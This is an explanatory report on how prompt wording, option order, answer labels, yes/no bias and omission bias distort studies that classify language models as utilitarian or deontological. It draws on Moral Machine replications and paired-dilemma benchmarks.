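# Measurement artifacts in classifying language models as deontological or utilitarian

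## What is measured when a model is called deontological or utilitarian?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). People ask chat products built on these models about moral questions, and researchers test the models with dilemmas that psychologists give to human subjects. Many of these studies label a model utilitarian, deontological, or more utilitarian than its predecessor. The label is based on a percentage or an average of recorded answers. Those answers depend on what is morally at stake in a dilemma, but also on features with no moral content, such as which option the researcher listed first. An artifact is a change in the measured result caused by how researchers ask or score the question rather than by what is morally at stake.

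### The two theories

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. On this view, a past promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, also held that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic bad, that everyone's pleasure and pain count equally, and that the right act is the one with the greatest total balance of good over bad. Other consequentialists drop some of these claims and treat things such as knowledge or friendship as good in themselves. These distinctions seldom matter in studies of language models, because the dilemmas used mostly compare numbers of lives.

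A deontologist judges a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In the most familiar versions of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their effects, and a person may not make such a choice even to prevent other people from making several of the same kind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007).

Two cases have become the standard way to contrast the theories. In the trolley (or switch) case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains that psychologists call support for either act "characteristically utilitarian" because it maximizes well-being for more people, and opposition "characteristically deontological"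 because it conforms to the norm against killing.

Many deontologists would pull the lever in the trolley problem. The encyclopedia's entry on deontology includes a version of the theory on which redirecting an existing threat from many people to one does not count as causing a death in the forbidden sense, although starting a trolley toward the one would. Pulling the lever is therefore compatible with both theories, and only the footbridge case separates them at all clearly. Even being willing to sacrifice one person for five doesn't make someone a utilitarian. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out that utilitarians make a much more radical claim, that maximizing everyone's well-being, impartially, should be our only aim.

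For these reasons, this report defines the two words narrowly when they describe answers. An answer is utilitarian if it accepts a harm or a broken rule for the sake of a better overall outcome, and deontological if it keeps the rule even though the outcome is worse. A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several.

### Four instruments and the numbers they produce

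The simplest instrument is a forced-choice sacrificial dilemma, which accepts only listed answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl with their exact wording. The prompt includes a reminder that the model knows the Trolley Problem, followed by "Should I pull the lever? Answer only with Yes or No", and a request for the number of people who will die. Himmelreich sent this to each model 1,000 times and counted every "Yes" as utilitarian. The resulting percentage puts utilitarian and deontological answers at opposite ends of one scale. Gawronski and Ng object to such a scale because a higher score may reflect more concern for outcomes or less concern about breaking the rule, and the percentage does not distinguish the two.

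Agreement scales use general statements instead of cases. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues developed, has nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four concern instrumental harm, for example that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Five concern impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when a donation would do a great deal of good. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to fifteen models, with six versions of the instructions and ten repetitions of each, for a total of 540 ratings per model. The result is a mean for each subscale. The human sample they used for comparison averaged 3.31 on instrumental harm and 3.65 on impartial beneficence. Kahane and colleagues found that the two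 dimensions are independent in ordinary people, so there is no obvious way to combine the two means into a single utilitarianism score.

Another test is based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues about a self-driving car whose brakes fail and which must kill one of two groups. Takemoto later turned the scenarios into prompts for language models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reprints one of them. In Case 1, the car drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal; in Case 2, it swerves into a barrier and kills the two adults and the boy inside. The model must name the better case in one word. A single reply doesn't show which attribute influenced the choice, because the two groups differ in several respects. The researcher therefore collects replies to tens of thousands of scenarios and estimates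 an average marginal component effect for each of nine attributes, which is the difference between the probability of sparing characters who have the attribute and the probability of sparing those who lack it. If a model spares the larger group in 80 of 100 comparisons and the smaller in 20, the effect for group size is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Group size is the attribute that bears most directly on utilitarianism. Others cover age, gender or lawfulness, and one records whether the model favours swerving or driving on.

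The last instrument classifies the reasons a model gives for its choices. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 crash scenarios and had models explain their choices. A separate judge model then tagged each explanation with one or more of sixteen rationales, eight of which the researchers had classed as consequentialist and eight as deontological. Their main score subtracts the deontological share of the rationales from the consequentialist share and runs from −1 to +1. An explanation with three consequentialist rationales and one deontological one scores 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. A second score, from 0 to 1, uses only the decisions and measures the extent to which the model saves the larger group when the groups differ in size. A model whose reasons are classified as deontological may therefore still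 make choices that look utilitarian.

A model's classification depends heavily on the list of rationales and how each one is labelled. Samway and colleagues class "Save the Strong" as consequentialist, and "Favor Humans" and "Pick Randomly" as deontological. These labels are defensible, but a consequentialist could also favour humans over pets because humans have more well-being to lose, and could flip a coin between two equally good outcomes without consulting any rule.

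### One answer on its way to a label

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model responds to the trolley case.

To write the prompt, the researcher has to decide whether to describe the scenario or only name it, whether to ask "Should I pull the lever?" or "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", which answers to allow, and what order to list them in.

The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete, for example "Yes, one person will die." The researcher chooses the model version, the number of replies to collect and the temperature, a setting that makes replies more varied as it increases. There is no standard temperature across studies. Marraffini and colleagues set it to 0.5, Oh and Demberg to 0.6, and Samway and colleagues to 1.0 for standard models, while Himmelreich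 used the provider's default.

Next, a rule must convert this text into an option. Any rule will do for this text, but it is harder to classify a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't provide a straightforward answer" and then discusses the dilemma at length, as some of GPT-4o's replies did in Himmelreich's data. Himmelreich puts such a reply in a category called "Other", alongside "Yes", "No" and outright refusal. Oh and Demberg search the text for fixed patterns and drop every reply that does not settle on one case, which removed about a fifth of the replies when they replicated Takemoto's test on a Llama 2 model. When a reply lacks a valid choice and reason in the required format, Samway and colleagues send the prompt again, up to ten attempts in total. A model that often gives such replies would therefore look quite different in the three datasets.

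The researcher now codes our "Yes" as a 1 and averages it with the other ones and zeros. She must decide whether to keep unusable replies in the denominator and, most importantly, which dilemmas to include. When Himmelreich described the scenarios in full, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 100% of the time in the trolley case and 0% in the footbridge case. The average is 50%, which fits neither case, and a test with more trolley cases than footbridge cases would raise it without any change in the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a broader set of twenty dilemmas, which also covers omissions, redistribution and assisted dying, and specifies in advance which course in each follows cost-benefit reasoning and which follows a rule.

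The last step is assigning the label, which requires choosing a standard of comparison. A model that gives utilitarian answers 60% of the time counts as utilitarian if the threshold is 50%, but it would look deontological compared with a human sample at 70% or another model at 90%.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Psychologists distinguish a test's reliability, or consistency, from its validity. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) explains that forms of reliability include test-retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same respondent takes the same test on separate occasions, and parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores across equivalent versions of the prompt. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Drawing on earlier work on measurement, Lin adds that a test is valid only if the property exists in the respondent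 and changes in the property cause changes in the score.

An unreliable test cannot show much validity, because its correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40, for example, caps the correlation at about 0.63. But a reliable test is not necessarily valid. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time, though one can learn very little about the water from it.

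The danger of mistaking reliability for validity is greater with language models than with people, because high test-retest reliability is easy to get. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs agree almost perfectly whatever the question measures.

Suppose a model, M, answers "Yes" to every yes-or-no question. One researcher gives M twenty sacrificial dilemmas, ends each with "Do you approve of the sacrifice?", and runs the set fifty times. M scores 100% utilitarian in every run. Another researcher uses the same dilemmas but asks "Do you oppose the sacrifice?", and M scores 0% in all fifty runs. Both results are perfectly repeatable, but both labels are wrong, because neither the lives at stake nor the rule against killing affected M's answers. Pooling the two sets gives 50%, but M is not a moderate either, because it has no moral leaning.

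M is exaggerated, though perhaps only slightly. Himmelreich reports that GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" to every version of the trolley question, including one that reversed the meaning of "Yes" and "No", and admits that it is unclear how to interpret this.

### Why the usual trolley question is fragile

The standard wording is unusually prone to this kind of error. Huang observes that the answer token in a yes-or-no question combines three things: the verdict (endorsing or rejecting the proposal), the answer word, and the printed position of the option. Gawronski and Ng add that the utilitarian option is typically an action and the deontological option an inaction, an overlap that existed in dilemma research before such dilemmas were given to language models. The utilitarian answer to "Should I push him? Yes or No" is therefore the affirmative verdict, the word "yes", the first option on the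 page, and the act.

Gawronski and Ng describe a variant of the footbridge case in which, unlike in the original, doing nothing gives the better outcome and the moral norm calls for action. A man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it and save the five, and a bystander could grab his arm to stop his fall. The table shows how a researcher would score six invented respondents, each with a single fixed habit, on this variant and three wordings of the original case.

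| Respondent's only habit | "Should I push him? Yes or No" | "Should I push him? No or Yes" | "Should I refrain from pushing him? Yes or No" | "He is falling. Should I grab his arm? Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the greater number | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | Utilitarian |
| Keeps the moral rule | Deontological | Deontological | Deontological | Deontological |
| Writes "yes" | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | Deontological | Deontological |
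| Picks the first option | Utilitarian | Deontological | Deontological | Deontological |
| Chooses to act | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | Deontological |
| Chooses not to act | Deontological | Deontological | Deontological | Utilitarian |

A study that uses only the first wording would get only the first column of results, which classifies four of the six respondents as utilitarian and two as deontological. Only one of the utilitarian group bases its answers on the number of lives, and one of the deontological pair does not base its answers on rules.

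Real models presumably mix several of these tendencies with some response to the content, and the tendencies can offset one another. Reluctance to act lowers the score on the standard question while a preference for the word "yes" raises it, so a middling percentage does not show that both are absent. Even with all four columns, a respondent that prefers the affirmative verdict, whatever word expresses it, would produce the same row as one that prefers the word "yes". To tell those two apart, Huang had to replace "yes" and "no" in the answers with neutral labels such as A and B.

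## How much do the order and labels of the options change the result?

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels removes the bias toward either word, but position and label effects remain. A position effect is a bias toward the option printed first or last, regardless of its content. A label effect is a bias toward an answer label, such as A or Case 1, regardless of which option it marks. The clearest published example of these effects distorting results comes from the Moral Machine test, where a second team reran a well-known study with the labels and order changed.

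### Takemoto's study and its measure

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) used a program to generate 50,000 crash scenarios and gave them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GPT-4, which cost more to run, received 10,000. He concluded that most of the models, like most people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 was the exception on group size, slightly favouring saving fewer people.

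These conclusions are based on the average marginal component effect, which is how often a model spares groups with an attribute minus how often it spares groups without it. For group size, if p is the share of choices that spare the larger group, the effect is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It ranges from −1 to +1 and is 0 when the model spares the larger and smaller groups equally often.

"Marginal" here means that the figure averages over everything else that varies between scenarios, including the case label. The averaging removes the label's influence only if choosing Case 1 spares the larger group as often as choosing Case 2 does. The human experiment addressed this by randomising which outcome appeared on the left of the screen, according to the documentation of Takemoto's files, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023).

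### The flaw in the scenario generator

Oh and Demberg first repeated the Llama 2 part of Takemoto's study, using 50,000 scenarios and his settings. After dropping replies that chose neither case, they found nearly the same preferences. They then changed the prompt in three ways without changing its moral content. The reversed-label variant keeps the descriptions in place but labels the first one Case 2 and the second Case 1. The reversed-content variant keeps the labels in place and swaps the descriptions. The last variant replaces "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

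With reversed labels, Llama 2 strongly favoured whichever option was labelled "Case 1". With letter labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave an invalid answer, and almost all of its measured preferences flipped. The researchers found these flips suspicious because the effects were large and statistically significant, whereas a model that always picks the same option should show no preferences in a balanced test.

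This happened because the program that wrote the scenarios did not distribute the groups evenly between the two cases. Among the scenarios about group size, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answers "Case 1" therefore spares the larger group in 75% of these 8,342 scenarios, and its effect for group size is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. A researcher would call this model utilitarian, although its answers don't depend on what the scenarios say. A model that always answers "Case 2" scores −0.50 on the same scenarios and appears to prefer saving fewer people.

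Oh and Demberg rewrote the generator so that each attribute value was equally likely to appear in either case. In the new set, Case 1 spares the larger group 4,098 times and the smaller one 4,263 times. A model that always answers "Case 1" now spares the larger group 49% of the time, for an effect of −0.02, so it no longer appears utilitarian.

Species, age, social status, fitness and gender had the same problem, each with a split of about three to one. Always giving the same answer therefore produced a complete moral profile, which can be compared with the profiles Takemoto reported.

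| Attribute | Always "Case 1" mostly spares | Llama 2 7B, as reported | Always "Case 2" mostly spares | PaLM 2, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Larger group | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group |
| Species | Pets | Nearly neutral | Humans | Humans |
| Social status | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Fitness | Fitter | Fitter | Less fit | Less fit |
| Gender | Men | Men | Women | Women |

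PaLM 2's profile matches a preference for "Case 2" in every row, including the odd result that it would rather save fewer people. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to justify such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, even where the groups were equal or its choice killed the larger one. We would expect this if the label decided the answer and the reason came afterwards, but that is only a conjecture because Oh and Demberg did not rerun PaLM 2.

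The match for Llama 2 is weaker than it looks. Only 53% of its valid replies in the replication were "Case 1", and a lean of that size, if unrelated to content, would produce a group-size effect of only +0.03. So the flaw makes the original figures untrustworthy, but we can't tell how far off each one is unless the models answer balanced scenarios.

### How many answers changed

Oh and Demberg ran the balanced set on several models from 2023 and 2024, and tested four of them with more variants of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that switched from the outcome chosen under the original Case 1/Case 2 prompt.

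| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) and (B) as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Labels swapped, descriptions in place | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Descriptions swapped, labels in place | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Double bars between sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Triple # signs between sections | 22 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Instruction put as a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
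| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| Ban on starting the reply with "I" | 87 | 6 | 34 | 12 |

A model that chose at random would switch its answer on about 50% of the scenarios. Much higher rates suggest that the model has a fixed preference under each prompt and that the two preferences conflict. When Oh and Demberg combined the letter labels with the ban on "I", 97% of Llama 2's answers switched, because it had mostly chosen "Case 1" under the original prompt and now always chose "(B)".

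Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all sixteen versions of the prompt (these eight formats, each with both sets of labels) in 12.6% of the scenarios, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%. For the other two models the figure was practically zero. The test is strict, since one different answer in sixteen counts as a failure.

Mistral's results suggest that it favours a position on the page, rather than a specific label as Oh and Demberg conclude. It switched outcomes 78% of the time when the descriptions traded places, but only 10% of the time when the labels moved. A model that preferred the label "Case 1" would have switched when the labels moved. A researcher who randomised only the labels would have judged Mistral to be stable.

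### Which preferences survived

On balanced scenarios, many attributes had close to zero effect on the two OLMo models' choices. One of these models chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B were less influenced by the label and still showed clear preferences on several attributes, though many of these preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto reported. Oh and Demberg found it hard to conclude that the models had any preference on fitness or swerving.

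They also isolated about 1,000 scenarios for each attribute in which the two groups differed in that attribute alone, and compared the original answer with the answers to a variant under both sets of labels. A scenario counted as flipped if the three answers were not identical. Random answers would flip 75% of scenarios, since three coin tosses agree a quarter of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average flip rate was 16% for humans against pets, 22% for group size, 45% for social status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender. This model's preferences for saving humans and for saving more lives therefore look real, while its apparent preference between men and women is close to noise. They did not run this second test on the GPT models, so we can't tell from this study whether those models' preferences would have held up.

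Oh and Demberg draw the stronger conclusion that even the large models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. Their main support is a control in which one option kills people and the other spares everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the Case labels, so it had understood the task. Llama 2 7B managed 90% with the Case labels and 51% with the letters, so at least part of its trouble was following the format. But a model that can reason might also answer easy questions consistently and hard ones inconsistently. A respondent with no view on whether an athlete should live rather than an overweight man would be swayed by the layout without any failure of reasoning.

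The remaining preference for larger groups is also only modest evidence of utilitarianism. In the group-size scenarios, the larger group consists of the same characters as the smaller one plus at least one more, so a model has little reason to spare the smaller group instead.

### The larger studies that followed

A month after Oh and Demberg's paper appeared, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) reported results for 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They generated the scenarios "following our previous methodology", kept the earlier prompts, and reused the 2024 results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B. The article does not mention the order of the options or any balancing. They may have corrected the scenario generator without saying so, but a correction could not have affected the reused results.

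If the generator was unchanged, always choosing the same label or position could produce a group-size or species effect of about 0.50 at most. The GPT-4 family scored above 0.9 on both attributes, so its answers must have depended on the content. An effect of 0.3 or 0.4 could come from label or position alone.

The comparison between passengers and pedestrians is the most vulnerable to label preference. In all 24,831 original scenarios that pitted passengers against pedestrians, each group always had the same label, so a model that always chose the same label could produce an effect of −1 or +1. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.7, and that a later version favoured pedestrians, at +0.7. An update that switched the model's preference from one label to the other would have produced the same reversal. Whether the car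 swerved also coincided perfectly with the label in 24,805 scenarios, so a preference for doing nothing could not be distinguished from a preference for a label.

The study's best-known claim is that larger open models come closer to human judgment. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto measure this with the Euclidean distance between a model's nine effects and those of the human participants, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The human values they quote for eight of the nine attributes imply that a model with no preferences, whose effects are all 0, would be about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human profile. The median open-source model in their study was at 1.2. Because the scenarios are unbalanced, a model that always chose "Case 1", or always chose "Case 2", would be about 1.6 away on the six main attributes alone. An unbalanced test therefore makes a model that favors one label look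 less human than one that chooses at random. Small models favored particular labels most strongly in Oh and Demberg's experiments, so a decline in label effects with size could account for part of the trend.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, again generating the scenarios by the 2024 method, and found that a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%. The trend may well be real, but these studies cannot show whether larger models have become more human in their moral preferences or have merely stopped favouring a label.

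### What counterbalancing leaves behind

Counterbalancing means presenting each item with an irrelevant feature both ways round, equally often, so that the feature's effect cancels in the average. It would have prevented the false profiles in the table above. But even though a model that chooses only by position expresses no moral view, it still averages exactly 50%, just as the always-"Yes" model did once its two sets of answers were pooled. A model that weighs both considerations and chooses each side half the time gets the same score, but has something like a balanced moral outlook.

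The same problem affects models that respond partly to content, because answering by position pulls their averages toward 50%. Suppose model X answers 60% of dilemmas by position and gives the utilitarian answer to 90% of the rest. Its balanced score is 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 90% = 66%. Model Y has no position habit and gives the utilitarian answer 70% of the time. Y ranks higher on the averages, although X is more utilitarian when it answers based on content.

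A researcher can recover the difference between X and Y by asking every dilemma in both orders and comparing the two answers to each. X gives the utilitarian answer both times on 36% of dilemmas, the deontological answer both times on 4%, and switches on 60%. For Y the figures are 70%, 30% and 0%. The overall utilitarian rates, 66% for X and 70% for Y, don't show how often each model switches. Researchers should not simply discard the switched pairs, because these may be the closest calls for the model, in which case the remaining dilemmas would be an easier set.

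Averages can also obscure large order effects in newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of violations of differing severity, covering seven kinds such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, and presented every pair in both orders. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first token. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form a consistent one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second mildest. GPT-5.2 changed least, but its results still differed in three of its six sets.

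When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Some of the mismatch comes from pooling sets of different severity rather than from order. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable. Still, a reader who saw only the averages would have inferred a shared moral hierarchy that the separate answers do not support.

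### Separating label from position

Different swaps reveal different habits, so a study can identify these effects as well as cancel them. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models on 1,367 moral questions with two possible actions each. It measured symmetric moral consistency, the share of questions on which a model chooses the same action before and after a swap. Besides the two swaps that Oh and Demberg used, it included a full swap, in which each description moves together with its label. The table gives the expected behaviour of three kinds of respondent, a model that comes close to each, and that model's consistency on the 680 questions with no clearly right answer.

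| What drives the answer | Descriptions swapped | Labels swapped | Both move together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Same action | Same action | Same action | Mixtral 8x7B: 88%, 88%, 86% |
| Position | Switches | Same action | Switches | Gemma 2B: 32%, 88%, 40% |
| Label | Switches | Switches | Same action | Llama 2 13B: 19%, 11%, 90% |

With only the full swap, Llama 2 13B would have appeared to be among the most consistent models in the study, even though it chose "B" nearly every time. Biases also differ between tasks. A Mistral 7B model responded mainly to labels on these questions, whereas the one in Oh and Demberg's crash scenarios responded to position. A correction estimated on one test therefore cannot be applied to another.

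Zhou and colleagues combine the three rates into a "mitigated" consistency score. They estimate the position effect from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label-swap rate and the other two rates. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They estimate the label effect the same way, with the full-swap rate in place of the label-swap rate. They then multiply each rate by 1 − 0.1D, where D adds or subtracts the two estimates depending on the swap, and average the results to get the score.

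The score is harder to interpret than the three raw rates it is built from. A large gap between the label-swap and full-swap rates raises the estimates of both the position effect and the label effect, so Llama 2 13B scored high on both, although its raw rates fit a label habit almost perfectly. The signs in the published formula are also puzzling, because a position effect inflates the label-swap rate and the formula raises that rate further.

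Averaging a model's answers over the original prompt and its three swaps cancels the effects of position and label, because each action appears twice in each position and twice under each label. The three consistency rates show how much of the average reflects content. Two of the four arrangements print B before A, an unfamiliar format that can itself confuse a model. With the letters in that order, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on Oh and Demberg's no-dilemma questions fell from 98% to 79%. A study that uses these arrangements therefore needs some questions with obvious answers to distinguish confusion about the format from indifference to the dilemma.

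Changes to the prompt help only partly. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues raised average consistency on the ambiguous questions from 54% to 72% by removing the labels and having the model repeat its preferred option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found that neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step eliminates the bias. The problem also persists in more capable models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge machine-learning research, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, even though it usually identified the flaw the researchers had planted.

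## Is a preference for doing nothing being counted as deontology?

The deontological answer is usually to do nothing, so a model that prefers inaction in every situation would get a deontological score even if the order and labels of the options were perfectly counterbalanced. People can have this preference too. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of tests of high-stakes moral decisions, explains that someone may hold back because they do not want to get involved, rather than because they lean towards deontology or utilitarianism.

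Omission bias is a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. Detecting it requires two versions of a dilemma that have the same two possible outcomes but differ in which one follows if nobody acts.

### Models and people on the same dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with human participants on dilemmas of this kind. In the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, and others set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would.

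In the dilemmas about self-interest, the models were more altruistic than the participants. In the dilemmas about rules, they usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants. A researcher who had used only the first set might have described the models as unusually devoted to the general good, and one who had used only the second might have called them deontologists.

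Cheung and colleagues preregistered a second study with 490 people and found the same omission bias. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change a model's decision even when the physical act stayed the same. The human participants did not tend to answer "no".

The researchers then tried everyday conflicts from Reddit, where people had asked whether they were in the wrong. They asked about both doing something and not doing it. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. These figures measure the tendency to say "no" rather than omission bias, but PsyPost reports that the models also showed strong omission bias in these cases.

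In the usual sacrificial dilemma, a preference for doing nothing and a tendency to say "no" both raise the deontological score. Cheung and colleagues suggest that both tendencies come from fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The tendency to say "no" may have several parts, which Huang separates in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026).

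### The injured deer

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger set of paired dilemmas. They started with 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, an existing collection, and had GPT-5 write two versions of nearly all of them. In the action version, the model must decide whether to start something. In the omission version, the same thing is about to happen, and the model must decide whether to stop it.

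In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. A friend in the car knows how to euthanize it humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the omission version, the friend will go ahead unless the driver intervenes, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?"

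| "Have your friend do it?" | "Stop your friend?" | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions | Consistent, for euthanasia |
| No | Yes | Keeps suffering in both versions | Consistent, against euthanasia |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

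Lee and colleagues gave 218 pairs to eight models. They put the two versions in separate prompts and allowed only "yes" or "no", with no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each category, with both kinds of consistent answer combined. Random answers would put about 50% of pairs in the consistent category and about 25% in each of the other two.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
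|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |

Gemma 3 12B chose inaction in both versions of more than half the pairs. A researcher who used only the action versions would have recorded this inaction as opposition to the act, while one who used only the omission versions would have recorded it as willingness to let the act happen.

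Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate of the eight, but it also intervened in both versions of 23% of the pairs. A test in which the utilitarian answer is always to act would tend to make this model look more utilitarian than it is. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reading all three rates together.

The larger model had the lower omission rate in each of the three families tested at two sizes. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because the models may also differ in training. Omission rates in the five other models they tested ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. GPT-4o also had an action bias of 9%, so its two biases nearly cancel in an average over both versions, even though it reversed its preferred outcome in about 15% of the pairs.

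### What raises or lowers the omission rate

The rates above would be lower on a random selection of dilemmas. To choose the 218 pairs, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 657 usable pairs in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a pair only if at least one role favoured the act in both versions and at least one opposed it in both. The utilitarian and the deontologist took opposite sides in 166 of the 218 pairs.

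The eight models had an average omission rate of 30% on the chosen pairs, 17% on a random draw from all 657 pairs, and 12% on a draw from the rejected pairs. The five additional models averaged 17%, 7.5% and 6%. Lee and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that their method finds dilemmas that bring out omission bias, and they show that scenario length and amount of harm explain the effect less well. That seems right, but it means Gemma's 55% isn't an estimate of how often it defaults to inaction on moral questions in general. The comparison between models is safer, since they all answered nearly the same pairs.

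A habit of saying "no" could also raise the omission rate, because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Two more questions about the deer would help to separate this habit from a preference for inaction: "Will you leave the deer as it is?" while the friend waits, and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" once the friend is ready. A model that prefers inaction would answer "yes" to both, while one that habitually says "no" would appear to prefer action.

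Some of the measured omission bias probably comes from this habit, because Cheung and colleagues found the habit in most of the models they tested. The exception was GPT-4o, which had the lowest omission rate of the thirteen models that Lee and colleagues tested. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the two teams used different dilemmas and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o.

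The instructions also matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt and averaged the results over the eight models.

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40 | 5 | 54 |
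| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the reversed default | 57 | 1 | 42 |

The last instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission rate from 6% to 68%, higher than Gemma 3 12B's starting rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model does better when it considers principles before committing to an answer, and that a tentative "no" leads it to rationalise inaction. Their check of the step-by-step replies only partly supports this explanation. Of 517 cases that had shown omission bias, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to action bias. Language about moral principles appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent, but also in 62% of those that changed to action bias.

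### Estimating consequences, norms and inaction separately

A pair of versions shows whether the default affects a model's answers, but not how much the moral norm or the outcomes affect them. The CNI model from moral psychology estimates all three influences: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I).

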